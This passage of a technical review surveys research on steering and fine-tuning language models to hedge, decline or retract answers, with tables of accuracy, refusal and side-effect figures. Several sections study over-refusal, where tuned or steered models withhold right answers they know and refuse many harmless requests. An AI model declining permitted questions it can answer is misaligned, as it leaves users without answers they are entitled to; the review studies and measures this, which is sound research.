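Teplica and colleagues found in *SCIURus* that most of the layers a model needs for its answers also matter for its uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the results above, but their probe predicted how often the model would be right, whereas the experiments here changed the confidence score it writes down. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating such signals as interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Both findings can hold if the layers that retrieve a fact also produce an internal estimate of correctness, and the model makes poor use of that estimate when it states its score.

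The same activations can contain mostly separate information about stated confidence and token confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer. These activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated token confidence. Most of the information they contained about each measure was absent from the other.

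However, a single MLP layer can write in many directions at once, so perpendicular directions can come from the same component. The three components shared by Qwen's confidence and recall circuits may work this way. Intervening only at the scoring step does not test this, but Miao and Ungar also tried steering the model while it rated and solved a problem in one reply. The further they pushed its stated confidence, the more its accuracy fell. They do not report the size of the drop, but it led them to move the rating into a separate pass.

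## Steering uncertainty while the answer is being written

Steering a model while it is answering, as Miao and Ungar did in their one-reply test, is riskier than changing a confidence score afterwards, because steering also affects the computation that produces the answer. But steering can change the answer's wording, for example from "Canberra" to "I think it's Canberra".

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They cut confident wrong answers by about 30% in relative terms but lost 2% to 4% of the right ones.

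### A direction for hedging

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty as the doubt an answer's wording conveys. It equals one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing it. To measure it, they had Llama 3.1 70B score how decisive each answer sounded.

They then asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, with an instruction to hedge when unsure. They collected the questions that drew very uncertain answers (0.9 or more) and very certain ones (0.05 or less). At each layer, the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the question's last token, scaled to length one:

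$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{certain}}}{\|\bar{h}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{certain}}\|}$$

From the middle layers on, the two groups form separate clusters, and the three datasets give similar directions. Adding the direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

The direction probably mixes hedging with refusing to answer, because the scoring counts a refusal as complete uncertainty. In one example, a model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it said it was unsure but still named the river. At 1.4, it withheld the name and said it couldn't verify it.

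### Setting the strength for each question

Ji and colleagues decided how strongly to steer a model by estimating how much its answers to the same question varied in meaning. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. This semantic entropy, *S*, ranges from zero if all ten answers agree to ln 10, or about 2.3, if all ten differ in meaning.

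Semantic entropy correlated only moderately with verbal uncertainty, averaging 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. The lowest correlation, 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, is partly an artefact of refusals. That model consistently declined 31% of PopQA questions. Because ten refusals all mean the same thing, these questions have high verbal uncertainty but low semantic entropy.

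The steering strength for a question *x* is the gap between the two measures:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S(x)}{\ln 10} - \text{VU}(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

VU is the verbal uncertainty, and the clip function keeps the steering strength between zero and a maximum chosen for each model. If a question's semantic entropy is 70% of its maximum and the answer sounds 10% uncertain, the strength is 0.6. If the verbal uncertainty already matches the semantic entropy, the strength is zero. The method never makes a model sound more certain, and it steers only answers that a detector has flagged as likely to be wrong.

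### Right answers, refusals and hedges

These are the averages over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
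| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Ji and colleagues wanted nuanced hedges more than refusals, but about two thirds of the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral came from answering fewer questions. In the other two models, more than half of the improvement came from hedging wrong answers.

The new refusals were fairly selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose by 8.8 points while right answers fell by 2.1 points, so about a quarter of the new refusals replaced right answers. If the model had refused at random, that share would have been about 60%, because 60% of the answers it originally attempted were right.

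Ji and colleagues attribute the lost correct answers to noise in the semantic entropy. When they asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the sampled answers they print all correctly named Auroras Encore but differed on details about the jockey and the race. Those differences raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, and the steered model declined to name the winner. The model could still produce the correct name, so the error was in the entropy estimate used to set the steering strength.

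Ji and colleagues report that the average verbal uncertainty of right answers rose from 0.17 to 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.06 to 0.10 in Mistral, but they did not measure how often steering added a hedge to answers the models knew. The average excludes right answers that became refusals, and the same increase could come from slight doubt about many answers or heavy doubt about a few. They did not force the models to answer the newly declined questions, so it is unknown how many the models would have answered correctly.

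Part of the benefit did not depend on the direction. When the researchers pushed flagged answers in random directions instead, Llama 3.1 8B still got about three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA and 36–40% of it on the other two datasets.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model must generate ten extra answers per question. A version that takes less computation used probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the question alone. It lowered the rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA only from 23.3% to 22.3%, and on PopQA it more than doubled the average verbal uncertainty of right answers, from 0.17 to 0.39. A developer with enough computing power for the ten samples could instead attach a standard warning to doubtful answers, which would leave the right ones visible.

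### Pushing a model to decline

Steering is much less selective without a separate estimate for each question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered 500 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for declining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

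The researchers built a confidence direction from 50 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. In half of them, the model had given its answer a much higher probability than the option to decline, and in the other half the two were close. The researchers added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the prompt, with these results:

| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
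|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy among questions answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | about 20% | about 50% |

The last row is the product of coverage and accuracy. Accuracy among the questions answered changed by only 5.5 points, while the number of right answers the user received changed by a factor of 2.5. If the questions answered under the low-confidence push kept the same answers under the high-confidence push, the model got about 51% of the additional questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Under the low-confidence push, the model therefore withheld many answers it could have got right, and it withheld answers almost regardless of whether they were right.

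The direction may also encode a preference for option five, since the researchers chose the questions partly by how probable that option was. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the model declines exactly when option five is the most probable, so the 67% figure nearly restates the result.

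### Making a model take an answer back

A model can also express doubt by correcting itself after answering. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this behaviour, which they call retraction, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model might wrongly name Hillary Clinton even though it can answer correctly when asked directly where she was born. The researchers collected wrong answers that the models had the knowledge to reject, along with right answers. Without intervention, the models retracted at most 26% of the wrong ones.

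Yang and Jia then trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated trivia and science questions. On the models' own answers, the probes predicted retraction much better than correctness. Yang and Jia therefore interpret the probes' output as the model's belief, at that moment, that its answer is right. They steered this belief using the difference between average activations after right and wrong answers to the same unrelated questions. Steering towards disbelief at the answer's last token made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards belief reduced retractions to nearly zero.

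The push towards disbelief made the model retract right answers almost as often as wrong ones. In one test, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer so that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't stop there. Without steering, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers and about 12% of its right ones. With the push, it retracted 97% of the wrong answers and about 96% of the right ones. The figures for right answers are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, which imply that the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

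These retractions do not show that the model lost any facts, because the test included only right answers that the model could confirm when asked about them separately, and the researchers steered only after the answer was complete. Most of the effect came from a change in the information that later tokens receive from the answer through attention. When Yang and Jia copied only this changed information into an unsteered model, it retracted 98% of its wrong answers. The push also made the model keep writing. When "is" was not added, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer in 74% of cases without the push and 0.2% with it. Under the push, it often added details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect a mistake.

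Steering a model towards doubt can improve its accuracy if it is done at the point of a mistake. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Yang and Jia steered Llama 3.1 8B towards disbelief at the token where it had made a mistake. The model then reached the right final answer in 20% of those cases, but the method required knowing where the mistake was.

### Confidence and commitment in reasoning models

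Models that write out long reasoning can respond to lower confidence by checking their work. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three such models, each with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. In 84–89% of their reasoning traces, the models proposed the same answer several times and no other.

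The researchers extracted one direction for confidence and another for commitment from the model's activations. To find the confidence direction, they interrupted the model after it proposed an answer, asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compared activations for high and low ratings. To find the commitment direction, they compared activations for the final proposed answer in a trace with those for earlier proposals, where the model had kept reasoning. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

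The confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" about as much as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction barely changed the confidence rating. In Olmo 3, for example, the rating differed by 4.7 points between pushing up and pushing down with the confidence direction, and by 1.1 points with the commitment direction.

Cheng and colleagues then steered along the confidence direction from an early proposal to the end of the trace. Lowering confidence lengthened the trace by 2,511 tokens on average and added three to six proposals. Raising it shortened the trace by 1,323 tokens. Accuracy changed little either way, but the researchers chose the steering strengths partly because they had little effect on accuracy.

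In a more realistic test, they pushed confidence slightly upwards either from the first token or after 5,000 tokens. The table shows changes averaged over five maths, science and general knowledge tests:

| Model | Accuracy (points), from the start | Accuracy (points), after 5,000 tokens | Length, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 | −0.7 | −15.2% | −7.1% |
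| Qwen 3 32B | −0.4 | +0.4 | −8.4% | −3.0% |
| R1 Distill 32B | −1.2 | −0.7 | −20.0% | −10.4% |

The largest drop the researchers highlight was on AIME, a maths competition, where Olmo 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% and the delay brought it back up to 79.2%. They suggest that early overconfidence keeps the model from reconsidering steps that the rest of its reasoning depends on. The evidence for this is thin, because AIME has only 30 problems. With four attempts at each, as in the paper's main sample, the drop amounts to six of 120 attempts. R1's accuracy on AIME was also lower with the delay (58.3%) than without it (60.8%).

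On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, steering toward more confidence from the start changed accuracy by −0.8, −1.0 and +2.3 points in the three models. These small changes give little sign that raising confidence damages factual knowledge. The test does not show the effect of lowering confidence from the start, which would be the correction for an overconfident model.

### Side effects of steering in general

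Steering one behaviour often affects others, as the overlap between confidence and backtracking illustrates. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A near-zero cosine similarity between the directions for confidence and knowledge is therefore weak evidence that steering one will leave the other unchanged.

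Tests with multiple-choice exams mostly find small losses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for moral values and retested them on 2,000 MMLU questions. At normal steering strengths, no model lost more than 2.25 points. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to stop four models from refusing harmless requests. In 14 of the 20 combinations of method and model, MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3 points or rose. However, one trained steering vector lowered Qwen-7B's accuracy by 29 points from a baseline of 62%.

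Losses are much larger when the model has to write freely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous people. A judge model gave the steered replies 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 when a prompt requested the behaviour instead. These averages cover all trials and may include steering strengths well beyond the useful range, which would exaggerate the harm done by careful steering.

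Both sets of results can be right. A multiple-choice question usually needs only one correct token, whereas a long reply gives steering many chances to push the text off topic. A model that keeps its MMLU score under steering could still give fewer correct answers in conversation, simply because its replies drift away from the question.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of side effect for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Increasing a method's strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The researchers steered towards particular concepts and did not test confidence, but their result suggests that any method for steering confidence should have to outperform a prompt telling the model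 to hedge when unsure.

Steering that improves factual accuracy can also make a model worse at using information in its prompt, which ordinary fact tests don't measure. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods that change a model's activations or token probabilities to make its answers more truthful. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a statement that contradicted its stored knowledge, then asked a question that required using the statement. The unmodified model answered 68.5% of the questions as the statement required. This fell to 51.9% with inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads, and to 26.7% with TruthX, which edits activations in a learned "truthful" space.

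TruthX had raised accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%, so a test without supplied documents would have shown only the improvement. Bi and colleagues blame the modified models' overconfidence in their stored knowledge, and found that these models gave higher logits to the old fact and lower logits to the new one. The questions required several steps, so some general damage to reasoning may also contribute. Whatever the cause, a developer whose model answers from retrieved documents needs to test that ability separately.

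### Strength, layer and token position

Beyond a certain strength, more steering usually adds harm without adding benefit. In Bas and Novak's tests, the intended behaviour peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength increased. Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B, which corrected 23 of 34 overconfident replies at 1.5 times the features' normal activity and 32 at 2.5 times, leaving only two for stronger steering to correct. At large strengths, the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues steered typically wrote until they reached the length limit and never gave an answer.

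A small push in the right direction can still have a large effect. The strongest push in Gemma 3 27B was about 6% of the length of the residual stream. If it was perpendicular to the rest of the stream, normalization shrank everything else by only about 0.2%, far too little to explain a 59.5-point change in how often the model declined. Steering confidence therefore does not necessarily cause the general loss of signal described earlier.

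Steering strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Ji and colleagues added a vector of length one at 17 successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B, so its effect accumulates. They also found Qwen2.5-7B much less sensitive than the other models because its activations are larger, and they set its maximum strength at 3.0, compared with 0.4 for Mistral.

The best layers for steering are often in the middle of the network or somewhat earlier, but they vary by model. In Gemma 3 27B, steering had the largest effect on how often the model declined to answer at layer 31, about halfway through. Yang and Jia could induce retractions by steering early to middle layers in Llama and Qwen but needed later layers in Olmo 2. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried many of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3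 70B. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering towards compassion at layer 29. Strong, uniform steering towards compassion sharply reduced coherence when applied beyond layer 30. These comparisons measured behaviour and fluency, so they do not show at which layers steering confidence would reduce factual accuracy least.

Steering every token of a question can disturb how the model reads the question and looks up the answer, while steering only the last token leaves the processing of earlier tokens unchanged. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that when competing methods were applied to all tokens at their strongest settings, MMLU scores collapsed and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. When the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, the competing methods scored about as well on MMLU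 as the paper's own method.

Another way to limit the damage is to choose which tokens to steer based on their content. Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token equally with two methods that check each token's position along the steering direction and skip it if it is already on the desired side. All three methods largely restored honesty and compassion in models given malicious instructions, but steering every token equally damaged general abilities the most and made the models repeat themselves much more in long conversations.

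## Fine-tuning models to hedge or to say they do not know

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so its effects end when the steering stops. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes the weights and could permanently erase facts. Researchers have used it to teach models to decline questions they can't answer and to hedge answers they are unsure of. Models trained to decline often give far fewer right answers, but in several experiments they retained many of the answers they had stopped giving. Training that teaches new facts can instead make a model give wrong answers about facts it knew before.

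### Relabelling the questions a model misses

Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced the recipe that most later work builds on, known as refusal-aware tuning. They argued that ordinary instruction tuning forces a model to complete an answer whether or not it knows the fact. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
2. Keep the correct answer as the label if the model got the question right, and replace it with "I don't know" if the model got it wrong.
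3. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled set.

Zhang and colleagues found that the tuned models became better at answering questions within their knowledge and declining the rest, and the tendency to decline carried over to other tasks. The method is still widely used. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that answer from retrieved documents.

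Tuned models also tend to decline questions they could have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this in Llama 3 8B after training it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They also tested it on NQ, which was not used in training. The table gives percentages of all questions. CRaFT is their own method, which selects the training questions more carefully.

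| Version of Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: right, wrong, declined | NQ: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8, 33.2, 0 | 40.3, 59.7, 0 |
| Original, with a prompt to admit ignorance | 53.9, 20.8, 25.3 | 31.1, 38.6, 30.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0, 38.1, 6.9 | 21.0, 48.5, 30.5 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4, 13.2, 41.4 | 17.2, 25.6, 57.2 |
| CRaFT, certainty filter only | 49.1, 18.0, 32.9 | 22.3, 41.6, 36.1 |
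| CRaFT | 43.5, 10.9, 45.6 | 19.0, 27.5, 53.5 |

Refusal-aware tuning cut wrong answers on TriviaQA from 33% to 13%, but right answers fell from 67% to 45%. The model lost about 52 right answers per 100 refusals, compared with about 67 if it had refused at random. Prompting the original model to admit ignorance was just as selective on TriviaQA. On NQ, prompting was more selective, losing 30 right answers per 100 refusals, compared with 40 after tuning.

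Refusals may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the correct answer as the label for every question, lowered the share of right answers on TriviaQA by 12 points and raised the share of wrong ones by 5. This control is imperfect because the model still declined to answer 7% of TriviaQA questions and about 30% of NQ questions.

### Two causes of over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two kinds of contradiction in the training data. The first, static conflict, arises when similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly names George Eliot as the author of *Middlemarch* but misses the same question about *Silas Marner*. The *Silas Marner* question is then labeled "I don't know" while the *Middlemarch* question keeps its answer, although the model represents the two almost identically. After training, the model may decline a question about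 *Adam Bede*, another of her novels, even if it knows the answer. The researchers compared the last-layer activations of answered and "I don't know" questions and found many oppositely labeled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay the same. Suppose the original model wrongly gives Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan, so the question is labeled "I don't know". Training on other capitals may improve the model's recall enough that it would now answer Astana. Because the label is still "I don't know", further training teaches the model to withhold a correct answer.

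To see how often this happens, the researchers briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and consistently. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%, but for only about 13% of those where it had started above 50%. These figures count any rise, however small, so part of the effect may come from training making the model's probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA, where the researchers measured correctness by sampling ten answers, only 12–23% of the questions that started below 50% improved.

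### Choosing cleaner training questions

CRaFT tries to remove both conflicts before training. It drops questions that the model missed but gets right more often after the brief training. It then keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain answers.

Filtering by certainty alone led to more right answers on TriviaQA and NQ than plain refusal-aware tuning, though also to more wrong ones. Adding the other filter mostly removed the gain. Across two models and four tests, the full method gave fewer right answers than plain refusal-aware tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues still rate CRaFT higher in all eight because their Truthful Helpfulness Score puts a price on wrong answers. Their geometric definition simplifies to:

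$$\text{THS} = P_c - P_w \cdot \frac{P_c^{0}}{P_w^{0}}$$

*P<sub>c</sub>* and *P<sub>w</sub>* are the shares of right and wrong answers after tuning, and the zeros mark the original model's shares. The original Llama 3 8B was right about twice as often as it was wrong on MMLU, so in this score, avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing about two right ones. CRaFT scored 34 on MMLU and plain refusal-aware tuning scored 20, even though CRaFT answered 53% of the questions correctly and plain tuning 64%. A developer who values right answers more highly than this score does could reasonably prefer the plain method.

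Both methods also used four "I don't know" training examples for every ordinary one. The original model answered two thirds of TriviaQA questions correctly, so this mix greatly overstates how often it should decline and may itself cause over-refusal.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, looked for unreliable labels inside the network. A model may get a question right by a lucky guess, or miss one it knows because of the answer's format. They trained a linear probe on the activations for 10,000 TriviaQA questions to separate those the model got right from those it missed. For the remaining questions, they measured the distance from the probe's dividing line:

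$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. The researchers kept only the quarter of questions farthest from the line and labelled each one by the side it fell on.

This raised a combined score for answering known questions correctly, which penalizes both refusals and wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 77.3 with R-Tuning to 80.9 on TriviaQA, and from 69.9 to 81.9 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The model's score for declining unknown questions also rose slightly on both tests. For Qwen3-8B, however, the answering score on SciQ fell from 86.5 to 81.8. Clearer labels seem to reduce over-refusal in some cases, but the scores don't show how many questions the models answered correctly in total.

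### Recovering withheld answers with safety training

If a refusal-tuned model has merely learned to withhold answers, later training on something else might bring them back. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide such a test, although they set out to study how the two kinds of refusal relate. They trained three models with CRaFT to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and with a safety dataset to decline harmful requests but not harmless ones. They tried each kind of training alone, both in either order, and both mixed together. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly:

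| Model | Original | Knowledge only | Safety only | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 42.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 | 53.3 | 45.5 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 42.7 |

Gemma's right answers fell by 15 points after knowledge training, then rose by 14 after safety training. During safety training, its refusals fell from 37% to 24%, while wrong answers stayed at about 9%. The safety examples could hardly have taught the model so many trivia answers, so it must have been refusing mostly questions it could already answer. Llama regained about half of the right answers it had lost. Its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell from 65.5% to 42.3% after knowledge training and returned to 66.6% after safety training, so its ability to solve such problems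 had also survived.

Putting safety training before knowledge training did much more harm than the reverse. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 63% to 47%, compared with 62% when knowledge training came first, and it refused 75% of harmless requests, compared with 15%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can suppress answers broadly when knowledge training follows it. The models' internal directions for the two kinds of refusal are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they align best, so training one kind could easily affect the other. The researchers did not test whether this overlap causes the difference between the orders. They chose the better order partly by its results on these same tests, but the pattern is the same in all three models.

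### New facts can displace old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of learning new facts from that of fine-tuning itself. They asked the model each question several times, using a different set of examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did.

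They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, using the correct answer as the label for both, and tested it on held-out known facts. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When they trained the model on only known facts, accuracy stayed stable. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

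The damage depended on which parts of the network they trained:

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only, known and new facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it preserved most of the old ones. This fits the view that MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

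The researchers next used invented facts to find out why the model forgets old facts. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The new facts seem to interfere with old facts about similar things. A lack of storage space can't explain the forgetting, and neither can a general habit of guessing, which should develop whatever the names look like.

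When the new facts are needed, self-distillation can limit the damage. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained on both kinds of facts with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\bigr)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second is a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the teacher's. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

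The effect was smaller on ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from the highest level in any run but ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

Refusal-aware tuning should avoid most of this damage because it replaces the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The ordinary fine-tuning in the CRaFT comparison instead trained Llama 3 8B on the correct answers to questions it had missed, which may be why its wrong answers increased. Rewording the questions or briefly retraining the model, as described earlier, could help show whether the model has lost the old facts or now ranks other answers above them.

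### Flagging an answer without replacing it

A model can also give its answer and then add an "I don't know" flag. The user sees both, and researchers can count how often the model flags a correct answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes one such method, knowledge-weighted tuning, for Llama 3.2 3B.

The researchers sampled five answers to each training question and took the share of right ones as its knowledge score *K*. They then gave each example a weight in training:

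$$w = \frac{5K + 1}{6}$$

A question the model always got right had a weight of 1, and one it never got right had a weight of 1/6. For questions with a score of zero, the label was the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. The method therefore still teaches new facts, but weakly.

The labels depended considerably on how the researchers judged the sampled answers. On HaluEval, a general knowledge set, 67% of questions were labeled zero when answers had to match exactly, but only 48% were when a language model judged them. In many cases, the model had seemed to lack knowledge only because exact matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

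Accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 31.0% on HaluEval, 20.4% on the medical exam questions of MedQA and 62.7% on SciQ. For comparison, the researchers trained an R-Tuning model that also put the flag after its answer. The last column follows from the published accuracy and flag rates:

| Test | Method | Accuracy, ignoring flags | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
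|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 4% | 22% |

A model trained with R-Tuning flagged half of its right answers on HaluEval as unsure. Replacing every flagged answer with "I don't know" would have cut the share of questions answered correctly from 30% to about 15%, even though the model could still produce the right answers it withheld.

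Knowledge-weighted tuning flagged far fewer right answers than R-Tuning, but it also missed many more wrong ones. On HaluEval and MedQA, it separated wrong answers from right ones better, with a wider gap between the shares of each that it flagged. On SciQ, the gap was narrower, and it flagged few right answers mainly because it flagged few answers at all. The flag can be switched off when the model runs, leaving an ordinary question-answering model.

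### Hedging the model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids teaching new facts altogether by training a model on its own answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used it to make a model's wording reflect how consistently it gives an answer, without changing how often it gives that answer. The method has four steps:

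1. Sample ten answers to each question at random from the model's own probabilities.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Add a hedge that matches this share, from "impossible" (at most 10%) through "possible" (40–55%) to "certain" (above 90%).
4. Fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers.

Suppose nine of the ten samples name Woody Allen as the director of a film and one names someone else. Each answer naming Allen agrees with eight of the other nine samples (89%), so it gets the hedge "very likely". The remaining answer agrees with none, so it gets "impossible". Nine of the ten training examples still name Allen, so a model that learned them perfectly would name him as often as it did before fine-tuning.

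The researchers trained OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 5,654 PopQA questions. They added hedges with either a template, which put the hedge after the answer, or another model, which worked it into the sentence. They then grouped answers by consistency and scored how closely the certainty of the wording matched it. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to consistency scores 0.5. Training with hedges worked into the sentence raised PopQA scores from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79.

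They report accuracy only for OLMo 2 13B:

| Version | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, with a prompt to express uncertainty | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Tuned, hedge woven in | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Tuned, hedge after the answer | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Tuning lowered accuracy to 0.4 to 3.6 points below the original model's. This drop is small compared with that from refusal-aware tuning, though the models and tests differ. Eikema and colleagues also grouped sampled answers by meaning before and after training and found little change in how often each answer appeared. Asking the original model to express uncertainty gave higher accuracy than tuning did, but the model's wording matched the consistency of its answers much less well, with a score of 0.58 on PopQA.

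The accuracy scores have a serious weakness because they count an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it. If Woody Allen did direct a film, "It is almost impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" would count as right. With woven-in hedges, 54% of the tuned model's PopQA answers were described as "impossible" or "almost impossible". The scores therefore show that the model still produces the correct names, but a user might reject many of them because of the hedge.

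The hedges also reflect only the model's consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time learns to call that answer certain. Training a model to state calibrated percentages avoids this by using labels that show which answers were right, but it may also change the answers themselves. Tuning a model to hedge also caused needless doubt. With hedges woven into the answers, the confidence expressed in about 10% of PopQA answers matched the model's consistency less well than before tuning, and the largest declines were in answers the model gave consistently.

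### Rewarding a model for declining

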